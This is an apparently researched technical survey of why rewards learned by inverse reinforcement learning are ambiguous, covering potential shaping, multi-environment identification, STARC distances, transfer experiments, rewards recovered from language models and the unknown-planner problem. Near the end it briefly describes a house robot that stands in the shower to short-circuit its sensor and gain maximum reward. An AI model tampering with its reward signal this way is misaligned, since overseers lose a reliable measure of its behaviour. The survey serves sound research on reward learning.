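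Even a demonstrator whose tastes never change may break the assumption if the reward depends on what happens after an action. The river path had an average reward of 1 for both cyclists when it flooded one day in ten. If it floods every other day, the average stays at 1 for the cyclist who doesn't mind floods, but falls to −3 for the one who gets 2 on dry days and −8 on flooded ones. A model with a fixed reward for "taking the river path" fits the first cyclist in both environments, but not the second.

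### Rewards that depend on the next state

Letting the reward depend on the next state solves this problem but brings back the ambiguity from potential shaping, which no number of environments with the same discount factor can remove. Shaping now shifts all the Q-values in a state equally, whatever the transition probabilities, so it never changes a soft-optimal demonstrator's choices.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms gets the extra 10 for arriving in B from A, not for trying to leave. When the door sticks, the agent remains in A and gets the 1 for staying instead. An attempt is now worth 5.5 on average, and the agent chooses evenly again. The sticking door ruled out this rival reward only because the extra 10 was given for the attempt.

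More environments still help with the rest of the ambiguity, which comes from successor redistribution. The reward has $n^2k$ entries, $n$ of its dimensions are potential shaping, and each policy provides at most $n(k-1)$ numbers. The observer therefore needs at least

$$\frac{n^2k-n}{n(k-1)}=\frac{nk-1}{k-1}$$

environments to remove everything except potential shaping. For 10 states and 4 actions, this is 13.

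A construction (again elementary and not a published theorem) shows that $2n-1$ environments can be enough to identify the reward up to potential shaping. Suppose the $n$ states form a circle, and let $a$ be one of the actions. In the first $n-1$ environments, $a$ stays put and every other action moves the agent around the circle, by one place in the first environment, two in the second, and so on up to $n-1$. In the next $n-1$ environments, $a$ moves the agent by these distances and the other actions stay put. In the last environment, every action stays put. Let $D$ be the difference between the true reward and another reward that fits the same behaviour. The staying actions fix a number $u(s)$ for each state, and the moving actions then require that $D=u(s)-\gamma u(s')$ for every possible step from $s$ to $s'$, so the two rewards differ only by potential shaping.

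Almost every choice of $2n-1$ environments also works, by the same polynomial argument as before. With 10 states and 4 actions, the number needed is therefore between 13 and 19. With two actions, the lower and upper bounds are both $2n-1$, so 10 states need exactly 19 environments. Adding environments never removes the ambiguity from potential shaping.

Changing the discount factor can remove the shaping ambiguity. The shaping terms cancel along a path only if the demonstrator discounts by the same $\gamma$ that appears in them. If $\gamma$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the door works normally, the agent with the extra 10 leaves A on 98% of days instead of half of them. With enough environments at each of two discount factors, the reward can be identified up to a constant. An experimenter can't easily make somebody less patient, but can get the same effect by ending the task with a known probability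 after each step, as long as the ending itself is worth nothing to the demonstrator.

### A condition that holds but doesn't help

The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of the demonstrator's behavior, which data never provide. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the condition holds but the observer may still learn the reward with the wrong sign.

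Their demonstrator gets a reward of 1 a day in room B and nothing in room A, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. In the first environment, it ends up in A with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in A raises it by a small amount $\beta$ (here a probability, not the strength of the demonstrator's preferences). The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero. But the demonstrator can barely influence where it goes, so it chooses almost evenly between its actions, as it would if the reward were in A instead.

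With $\beta=0.01$, the demonstrator avoids the bad action in A on 50.2% of days, compared with the 49.8% it would under the opposite reward. After 50,000 visits to A, these predictions are only two standard errors apart.

The mistake matters in a third environment, where the agent can stay in A or move to B for good. The true reward sends it to B, while the reversed one keeps it in A on 96% of days. By the true reward, this costs 4.81 out of a possible total of about 16, including the entropy bonus. (The paper's definition of the third environment names the wrong starting room for this choice, but its figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

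Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines, to measure how close two environments are to failing the rank condition. In each environment, the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour form a flat surface. The two surfaces always share the direction that adds a constant to the reward. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between them excluding this direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

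In the example with two rooms, each surface is a line if we ignore constants. Sampling error widens each line into a strip, and the true reward lies in the overlap. The overlap is a small square if the strips cross at a right angle, but a long, thin diamond if they cross at a small angle $\theta$. The diamond's length is proportional to $1/\sin(\theta/2)$. In their theorem, if the demonstrator's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward in both environments, the loss in any other environment is at most a constant times $\hat\varepsilon/\sin^2(\theta/2)$. Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times larger.

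For soft-optimal demonstrators, the theorem's constant includes a factor of $\exp\bigl(2R_{\max}/(\lambda(1-\gamma))\bigr)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this factor alone is about 485 million. The theorem covers the worst case, so actual losses may be far smaller, but its guarantee is very weak for a realistic amount of data.

Their experiment does show the effect of the angle. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and the observer saw between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. As the angle increased, the learned reward was closer to the true one and worked better in a south wind.

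Cao and colleagues had already warned that the stability of their result depends mainly on whether the equations are well conditioned (not nearly singular). In random environments with many states, they often aren't. In two random environments with 900 states each, like the one in the earlier example, a bonus for being in certain states hardly affects any choice. Almost every such pair passes the rank test, but the observer still needs thousands of visits to each state.

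### Which environment should come next?

An observer who can choose among environments should look for ones that reveal something new. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a maze with three goals, where a demonstrator who always walks to the nearest goal reveals nothing about the other two, however often the observer watches. The paper's method keeps a probability distribution over rewards and finds the best single policy for that distribution in each environment. It then chooses the environment where that policy's expected return falls furthest below what the observer could expect if they knew the reward. The method ignores uncertainty that affects no decision in any available environment.

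Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after an initial phase of trying every environment in turn, the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In a new environment, some loss may remain however many demonstrations are added, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

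They compared the methods on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, chosen from a set of ten environments, and then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's worst loss in any of the new environments, for sets of environments that were all about equally different from one another and for sets with some near-duplicates and some outliers.

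| How the observer chose environments | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Most new information | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Largest expected loss (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| The same one every time | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments were equally different, nearly all the gain came from using more than one, and it hardly mattered how the observer chose them. The choice mattered more when some environments gave the same information as others. In a test with 100 random mazes, an observer who chose mazes by information did as well with 20 demonstrations as one who took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version of the selection method used in these tests skips the initial phase that the proof requires, and it did better without that phase.

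This method often picked unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders evenly, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method tends to avoid such mazes, because no policy can do much better than another there. An unsolvable maze is useful only if the demonstrator is soft-optimal. A person who sees that the goals are out of reach may give up, and their behavior would then reflect frustration more than the reward of each cell.

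Someone who already knows the reward can also choose environments to teach it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct the learner or stop it. They show that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their teaching method first selects environments that rule out different rewards, then looks within them for feedback that uses little of the teaching budget. With the same budget, learners taught this way lost less reward in new environments than learners whose lessons were spread uniformly.

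Most of these guarantees assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses. Villin et al. and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour both extend their results to demonstrators who fall short of the assumed model, but this adds an error that grows with the shortfall. More demonstrations don't remove this error, so the guarantee is useful only if the shortfall is small. If the demonstrator's planner could be anything, more environments would not help, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce any behaviour in every environment.

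## When does the remaining ambiguity lead to wrong decisions?

If an observer knows how the demonstrator chooses but has watched it in only one environment, many rewards still fit the behavior, and the observer has to work with one of them. Sometimes it doesn't matter which. A navigation app can recommend the river path to a cyclist on a dry day without knowing whether she prefers the road or the tram. When the river floods, the app has to choose between the road and the tram, and rewards that fit all her usual rides can lead to opposite recommendations.

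The test for harmless ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues propose captures this difference. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ produces, and $g(R)$ the answer the observer wants. The data pass the test if, for all rewards,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

They write this as $f\preceq g$. This relation, the refinement order, applies to data sources as well as uses, because both are functions of the reward. If $f$ and $g are data sources and $f\preceq g$, the observer learns at least as much about the reward from $f$ as from $g$.

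Even error-free data may not determine the best policy when transitions are random. Suppose a person ranks a good, a middling and a bad outcome without error. The ranking doesn't show whether getting the middling outcome for certain is better than an even gamble between the other two. Errors help, as they did with demonstrators. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the person compares short pieces of behaviour and errs less often when the difference in reward is larger, the error rates determine the reward of every possible step.

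### Planning in the same environment

A demanding use of a learned reward is to rank all policies by expected total reward. Learning algorithms often miss the best policy, so it helps to know which of two imperfect policies is better. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

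With a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and successor redistribution. Unlimited data from either demonstrator therefore determine the whole ranking of policies, in every environment and for every reward. In the two rooms, for example, the agent chooses evenly between its actions, which fits both the flat reward of −0.69 for every action and the reward with an extra 10 for leaving A. Starting from A, every policy earns −6.9 in total under the flat reward and 3.1 under the other, so all policies are equally good under either reward.

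The number of free dimensions is therefore a poor measure of harm. In the earlier count for 10 states and 4 actions, none of the 370 free dimensions affects any ranking in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

An optimal demonstrator reveals which policies are best, but guarantees the full ranking only when there is one state and two actions. Suppose a learning algorithm finds two policies that both take the river on 90% of mornings. On the rest, one takes the road and the other takes the tram. With rewards of (10, 9, 0) for river, road and tram, the policies earn 9.9 and 9.0 a day. With (10, 0, 9), the figures are reversed. The river is the best choice under both sets of rewards, so seeing the cyclist always take it can't show which policy to keep.

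### Measuring the distance between rewards

The test for harmless ambiguity gives only a yes or a no. To measure how badly two rewards disagree, Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is a poor measure of this disagreement. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 gives a distant reward that ranks policies the same way, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite order.

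Their standard version first replaces each reward with the shortest one (smallest sum of squares) that differs from it only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. It then divides the result by its length, which removes the units. Finally, it takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. If neither reward makes all policies equally good, the distance is $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the standardised rewards. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank policies the same way and 1, its maximum, when they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

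For the cyclist, the first step just subtracts the average of the three rewards from each of them. The distance between (10, 9, 0) and (10, 0, 9) is then 0.82. All rewards that make the river best lie on a 120° arc, so no two of them can be more than 0.87 apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. They measure loss as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, so the distance indicates how much of that gap a wrong decision could lose, but not how large the gap is.

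### New transition probabilities

Rewards that agree completely in one environment can differ by any amount in another. Skalse and colleagues consider an observer who learns a reward under one set of transition probabilities and uses it under another, where the reward can depend on the next state. They prove that for any action whose transition probabilities have changed, and for any number, some reward that fits the observations has that number as its average in the new environment.

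The proof requires the rival reward to satisfy two equations for each such action. Its average under the old probabilities must equal the true reward's average, and its average under the new probabilities must equal the chosen number. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

The river path, for example, floods on 10% of days and has an average reward of 1. A cyclist who gets 1,011 on dry days and −9,089 on flooded days also has an average of 1, so she behaves the same way. If floods increase to 11% of days, her average falls to −100.

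Skalse and Abate extend this to the STARC distance. If the new environment's transition probabilities differ for even one action in one state, every set of fitting rewards contains pairs whose distance there is arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. This holds for optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. So whatever the true reward is, at least one fitting reward is at a distance of about 0.5 or more from it.

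They illustrate the problem with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward pays 1 for each of these moves. A second pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so trying to go right earns an average of 1 under either reward. Both rewards pay the opposite amounts for the corresponding moves to the left, and nothing for moving straight up or down. On the slippery grid, they favour the same policies. If the grid dries out and every move succeeds, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

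### A new discount factor

Potential shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor changes. The table shows how often a soft-optimal agent in the two rooms leaves A when its reward includes the extra 10 but it plans with other discount factors. With the flat reward, the agent leaves A 50% of the time at every discount factor.

| Discount factor | Days in A on which the agent leaves |
|---|---|
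| 0.99 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.89 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 73% |
| 0 | 99.99% |

With a discount factor of 0, the agent in A compares only the immediate rewards, 9.31 for leaving and 0.31 for staying. In B it stays almost every day, because leaving subtracts an extra 9 from its reward.

A mistaken prediction doesn't always lead to a loss of reward, though. If the demonstrator's reward is flat, an agent that always leaves A loses nothing, since all actions give the same reward. If the demonstrator does get the extra 10, an agent that plans with the flat reward and chooses evenly loses 4.5 a day. The largest loss comes from inferring the mirror image of the demonstrator's reward, which subtracts 10 for leaving A and 1 for staying there, and adds 9 for leaving B. It fits the original behaviour equally well. With a discount factor of 0, an agent that follows it chooses the wrong action every day and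 loses 9 each time. The STARC distance between the demonstrator's reward and its mirror image is exactly 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any change in the discount factor, however small, provided that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next. An agent that gains $0.9X$ now and loses $X$ one step later breaks even at $\gamma=0.9$ but comes out $0.01X$ ahead at $\gamma=0.89$. If $X$ is large enough, that gain outweighs every other reward.

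### How extreme do the bad rewards have to be?

These theorems prove that some reward that fits the observed behavior fails, but they don't prove that an algorithm will return it. It would be strange to infer from a few bicycle rides that a cyclist's reward swings between 1,011 and −9,089. Smaller changes in the environment need more extreme rewards to do the same damage. If floods came every other day instead of on 11% of days, rewards of 26.25 and −226.25 would be enough to give the same average of −100.

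If all rewards lie between −10 and 10 and one percentage point of probability moves from dry days to floods, the average reward for taking the river path can't change by more than $0.01\times20=0.2$. The STARC distance doesn't reflect this limit because it removes the units. With a discount factor of 0.89, the reward with the extra 10 and its mirror image are still at distance 1, but the agent leaves A on 52% of days under the first and 48% under the second.

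Another way to limit wrong decisions is to assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate point out that this rules out successor redistribution, so their theorems about new transition probabilities no longer apply. But shaping averaged over the next state is still possible, and it usually causes the same failure. The following elementary argument, which is not a published theorem, shows this.

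In almost every pair of environments with at least two states and two actions, the only averaged shaping terms that the old and new environments share are constants. If a huge positive multiple of any other shaping term from the old environment is added to the true reward, the result still fits the old behaviour, but in the new environment the added term outweighs everything else. A huge negative multiple also fits and produces nearly the opposite ranking. The possible disagreement is therefore as large as before. This disagreement is generic for rewards on state and action, and universal for rewards that depend on the next state.

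Even so, a small change in the environment causes little error when the rival reward is moderate. Suppose the door between the two rooms sticks one time in a hundred. The agent now tries to leave A on 50.2% of days under the reward that adds 10 for trying, compared with 50% under the flat reward. If the bonus were 1,000, with the other entries scaled to match, the agent would try on 71% of days.

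Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in earlier work that a reward transfers exactly to a whole range of neighbouring environments only if the observer has identified it up to a constant. Observing one soft-optimal demonstrator never achieves this when the reward can be any function of state and action. But in 2024 they gave a condition under which a reward learned from one demonstrator transfers approximately when the transition probabilities change only a little. Their setting limits the size of the rewards, which excludes the extreme alternative rewards that the worst-case theorems rely on.

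Prior knowledge can exclude them too. Skalse and Abate sketch a version of their theory in which the true reward is drawn from a known probability distribution. If the true reward has a 95% chance of being simple, and the algorithm returns a simple reward whenever one fits, then any guarantee that holds among simple rewards holds with probability at least 95%. They give no general estimate of how often transfer would fail, which depends on the distribution for the given problem. The demonstrator's behaviour in one environment can't be used to check how that distribution divides probability among the rewards that fit.

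### Planning for the worst case or the average

An observer who can't narrow down the rewards can still choose a policy with all of them in mind. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the refinement test treats a tiny disagreement and a disastrous one alike. They instead define a loss for each use and choose the decision $x$ whose largest possible loss is smallest:

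$$\min_x\ \max_{R\ \text{fits the data}}\ \text{loss}(R,x).$$

The value of this expression measures how uninformative the data are for that use. Suppose the cyclist's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the river has flooded. Her rewards for road and tram could be (1, 0) or (0, 1), so choosing either one with certainty could lose 1. Choosing between them by coin toss limits the expected loss to 0.5, which is the best guarantee any decision can give. On a dry day, choosing the river guarantees a loss of 0, because it is best under every reward that fits the same data.

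This approach needs a limit on the size of the rewards. Without one, the worst possible loss in a new environment is usually infinite for every policy, so the method can't choose between them. The limit is an assumption that affects the answer.

In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli minimise the average loss over the fitting rewards. This is easy because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the one that is best for the average reward, or centroid. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the centroid is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to shifting and rescaling. This is the fitting reward whose free numbers $v(s)$ are all zero, because the set of rewards that Lazzati and Metelli average over lets each number vary equally far in both directions.

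In the two rooms, the centroid is the flat reward. With a discount factor of 0, an agent that uses it and chooses evenly among its actions loses 4.5 a day, whether the true reward is the one with the extra 10 or its mirror image. An agent that instead picks one of those two rewards at random loses either nothing or 9 a day. The average loss is the same, but using the centroid avoids the risk of losing 9.

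The centroid's advantage depends on which rewards go into the average. Lazzati and Metelli chose their set to give every policy equal weight, but they note that this balance may not hold in a new environment. They also don't assume that real demonstrators' rewards follow such a distribution. In their simulations, they compared the centroid's policy with one that imitated the demonstrator's visits as closely as possible, and the two were similar. This comparison doesn't measure how much reward the centroid's policy loses when the demonstrator's preferences favor new behavior.

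### What happens in transfer experiments

The ambiguity seems to do harm in practice when a reward learned in one environment is used in others. In the random environments of Villin and colleagues, a reward learned from a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's action frequencies from one environment. The worst loss from copying was 17% to 18% lower, whether the training environments differed from one another evenly or unevenly. This result goes against the usual argument for learning a reward, which is that it transfers better than copied behaviour.

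Once the demonstrations came from several environments, the best reward-learning method also beat a method that trains a single policy to cope with varied environments and transfers no reward. The single-policy method's worst loss was 1.7 times the reward-learning method's in the even case and 1.9 times in the uneven case. But when all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, and the test used only those environments, every method performed about equally well. Rewards were useful when the environments differed in ways that mattered and the observer had seen enough of those differences.

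*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how transfer changes as the agent spends more time in states the demonstrations didn't cover. It used RecSim, a simulator of recommendation systems in which user fatigue keeps the demonstrations within a narrow range of states. The experiment then suppressed each task's favourite genre, which pushed good policies out of that range. For every additional 10% of time in uncovered states, two existing methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, lost about 17 percentage points of return. The paper's own method showed no clear decline, with an estimated change of +2.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 8.3.

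The sharp decline comes from RecSim, a simulator where the problem was easy to produce, which may limit how far the result generalises. In two other test environments, a set of four connected rooms and a motorway, ordinary demonstrations already covered the features that determined the reward. Plausible changes to those environments didn't put the agent in unfamiliar situations as clearly, so the paper tested transfer only in RecSim.

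Better statistical methods can't replace the missing information. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to transfer a learned reward to a new environment, discount factor or level of randomness. They first fix a normalisation, such as a known reward for one action in each state, because without it the data don't define a single reward. They then compare learning the reward before planning with solving both problems together. The joint method is less sensitive to errors in the first stage, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment support the theory. With unlimited data, though, both methods give the same answer. They can both produce the wrong policy if the normalisation is false, for instance because doing nothing is worse for a very ill patient than for a mildly ill one.

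### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers often train language models with a reward, and researchers have begun trying to recover that reward from the models' behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) did this for toxicity in models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Both inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text, as the original reward did, and the one inferred from the larger model separated them more widely. For the smaller model, several distinct rewards led to the same or similar behaviour.

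The paper treats this as a strength because the alternatives may reflect the variety of human preferences. But several rewards can fit even when a single, known reward produced the behaviour, so finding several doesn't show that people's preferences differed.

The effect of the ambiguity again depends on how the reward is used. If all the rewards that fit classify the same text as toxic, a researcher can use any of them as a filter. Training a new model on one of them is riskier, because the new model may produce text that the original almost never wrote, and the rewards may score such text differently.

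A short calculation shows one kind of disagreement. A common training method maximises the reward of a complete reply, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. If training succeeds fully, the new model $\pi$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Anyone who knows both models and $\lambda$ can then calculate

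$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

but $c(x)$ can be any number for each prompt. The models' behaviour determines how much better one reply is than another to the same prompt. It doesn't determine whether a polite reply to one prompt earns more than a rude reply to a different one. This is harmless for choosing among replies, but not for a system that can also choose which prompts to answer.

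*Learning from Failures* (2025) aims to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on the preference pairs that an inferred reward fits poorly, and reports sharper, more stable results and provable gains in identifiability. With limited data, this may well lead to a better choice among candidate rewards. But if two rewards fit all the comparisons exactly, giving some comparisons more weight can't rule out either one. That would take a new comparison on which they disagree.

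## What can be inferred when the demonstrator's planner is unknown?

Nearly every result so far assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's planner, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Nobody has such a rule for real people, who procrastinate, misjudge probabilities and give in to temptation. Suppose the cyclist takes the river path and gets to work late every morning. She may not mind being late, in which case her reward explains the lateness, or she may mind a great deal but underestimate the ride each time, in which case her planner explains it.

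In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could infer the planner and the reward together. In their model, a planner $p$ is any function from rewards to policies, and a pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. As before, the observer already knows the environment and the exact policy. A state may include the whole history, so the policy also covers what the cyclist would do in a flood or after a bad night's sleep.

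### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward, so $p(R)=\pi$. The proof works in every environment. They consider only deterministic policies, but the same proof covers random ones.

When the planner is unknown, the observed policy $\pi$ rules out no reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 dimensions, and the policy leaves all of them free. It would leave only 10 free if the observer knew the demonstrator's planner and that planner was soft-optimal. The policy does rule out planners that never return $\pi$, whatever the reward.

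Armstrong and Mindermann connect the theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption. The demonstrator's behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the reward to the "ought".

### Three explanations that explain nothing

A degenerate decomposition reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour without explaining it. Armstrong and Mindermann give three such decompositions, using a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest.

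| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing, and rides by the river anyway |
| Greedy | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for the others | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for the others | She hates what she does, and always does what she hates most |

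All three predict every ride correctly, but an assistant that used their rewards to help her would act very differently depending on which one it used. With the first reward, it would have no reason to do anything. With the second, it would send her along the river every morning and make her late, and with the third, it would send her anywhere but along the river.

The third pair reverses the signs in the second, and the same trick works on any pair. For a planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

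$$-p(-R)=p\bigl(-(-R)\bigr)=p(R)=\pi .$$

So if $(p,R)$ is compatible with the policy, $(-p,-R)$ is too. Even if an observer found the cyclist's true planner and reward, her behaviour would fit equally well with the opposite reward and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before acting on it.

### Half of the largest possible loss

An assistant that can't tell which reward is right risks at least half of the largest possible loss, even if it looks for a policy that does tolerably well under all of the candidates. To see why, let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can earn under a reward $R$, and choose the $R$ for which the gap $M-m$ is largest. If the assistant's policy earns $V$ under $R$, it loses $M-V$ compared with the best policy. Under $-R$ every total changes sign, so the best policy earns $-m$, the assistant's policy earns $-V$, and the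 loss is $V-m$. The two losses add up to $M-m$, which is the largest possible loss, so at least one of them is half of it or more. Both rewards are compatible with anything the demonstrator does, so the assistant can't use the demonstrator's behavior to rule out the reward with the larger loss.

This argument comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), in which a learner receives a reward signal that a faulty sensor or a software bug may have altered. In one example, a house robot stands in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any alteration is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower is bad and the sensor wrong, or whether the shower is good and the reward for baking cakes is wrong. Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, because allowing every alteration removes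 any connection between the signal and the true reward.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the unknown planner takes the place of the faulty sensor. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, thought this step had taken little work and advised the authors to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves a similar bound for losses measured as a share of what is at stake. In its example, the agent is rewarded for being in one of two states but doesn't know which. Without discounting, no policy can guarantee losing less than half of the attainable reward, and alternating between the states loses half whichever one is rewarded.

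### Does the proof depend on freak planners?

The proof of the first theorem uses a strange planner that ignores the reward. The following elementary derivation, which is not a published theorem, shows that excluding such planners wouldn't solve the problem.

Suppose there are $N$ possible policies and $m$ possible rewards. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are $N^m$ planners. Those that assign $\pi$ to a particular reward $R$ can do anything with the other $m-1$ rewards, so there are $N^{m-1}$ of them, a fraction $1/N$ of the total. This fraction is the same for every reward. If the observer starts out regarding all planners as equally likely, whatever the reward, then

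$$P(\pi\mid R)=\frac{N^{m-1}}{N^m}=\frac1N\quad\text{for every }R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(R\mid\pi)=P(R).$$

The observer's beliefs about the reward are exactly what they were before the demonstrator did anything.

With 4 policies and 3 rewards, for example, there are 64 planners, and 16 of them fit the observed policy for each reward. Only one of those 16 ignores the reward. Excluding all four planners that ignore the reward leaves 60, of which 15 fit for each reward. The fraction that fits is still a quarter for every reward, so the behaviour still provides no evidence about the reward.

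The observed policy provides evidence about the planner. Of the 64 planners, 27 never return this policy, so the observer can rule them out. If the three rewards are equally likely at first, the probability that the demonstrator has the planner that always returns this policy rises from 1/64 to 1/16.

The first theorem therefore holds for every policy and every reward, and its derivation shows that the ambiguity also remains on average over all planners. This average is easy to define because the number of rewards is finite. With infinitely many rewards, an observer who treats the planner's responses to them as independent draws from the same distribution also learns nothing about the reward.

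Both results depend on every planner being possible, which is hard to believe for people. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million deterministic policies, so if a reward has only one best policy, a randomly chosen planner has about a one-in-a-million chance of returning it. A thirsty person with such a planner would be as likely to pour water on the floor as to drink it.

Even a slight tendency to succeed makes a demonstrator's behaviour informative about its reward. In the small example, suppose each of the three rewards has a different best policy, and the demonstrator follows the best policy with probability 0.4 and each other policy with probability 0.2. Observing the policy that is best for the first reward then raises that reward's probability from a third to a half. Parametric models of human bias rest on more detailed assumptions of the same kind.

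### Why more environments don't help

A flood was informative in Amin and Singh's experiments because the observer knew the cyclist would choose the best route still open. If her planner is unknown, choosing the road over the tram may mean that she prefers the road, or that she picks the option she likes least.

The derivation carries over to several environments if the planner takes both the environment and the reward as inputs. Suppose there are two environments with four policies each. If all planners are equally likely, the observed pair of policies has probability 1/16 under every reward. Each new environment lowers this probability by the same factor for all rewards, so the rewards' relative probabilities never change. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a third kind of unidentifiability, besides the representational and experimental kinds, that observing more tasks may not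 remove.

Much of this freedom comes from planners that behave in unrelated ways in different environments. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, suggest assuming that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. They admit that this isn't enough, because a demonstrator who always maximises $R$ behaves in every environment exactly like one who always minimises $-R$, and both plan consistently.

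Asking the cyclist what she wants doesn't avoid the theorem either, because her answer is another action, and a complete policy already includes it. To use the answer as evidence, the observer has to assume that she knows what she wants and tends to say so.

### Can simplicity choose the right explanation?

Learning algorithms often get around no-free-lunch theorems by preferring simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but if the points lie on a straight line, most people would choose the line. By the same reasoning, a planner that favors the river on odd-numbered dates and avoids it on even-numbered ones seems less plausible than a simpler one.

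Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, where $K_L(x)$ is the length of the shortest program in the programming language $L$ that outputs $x$. A simplicity prior gives each planner-reward pair a probability roughly proportional to $2^{-K_L}$, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability. This prior is a formal version of Occam's razor, and they argue that it favours the wrong pairs.

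1. *A pair contains the policy.* Anyone with a compatible pair $(p,R)$ can calculate $\pi$ by applying $p$ to $R$, which takes one short instruction.

2. *A policy is almost a degenerate pair.* Turning $\pi$ into a planner that always returns it, or into a reward of 1 for following it, takes only a few more instructions. The zero reward and the greedy planner are also very short programs.

3. *Degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest.* Start from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, and add these instructions. The result is a degenerate pair that is at most $c$ bits longer, where $c$ is the length of the additions. This is their Proposition 7.

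4. *Reversing the signs costs just as little.* Turning $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$ takes two negations, and two more turn it back, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$. This is Proposition 8.

5. *The reasonable pair is much more complicated.* By a reasonable pair, they mean one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. They conjecture that its complexity is well above the minimum. This is Conjecture 9, which they argue for but don't prove.

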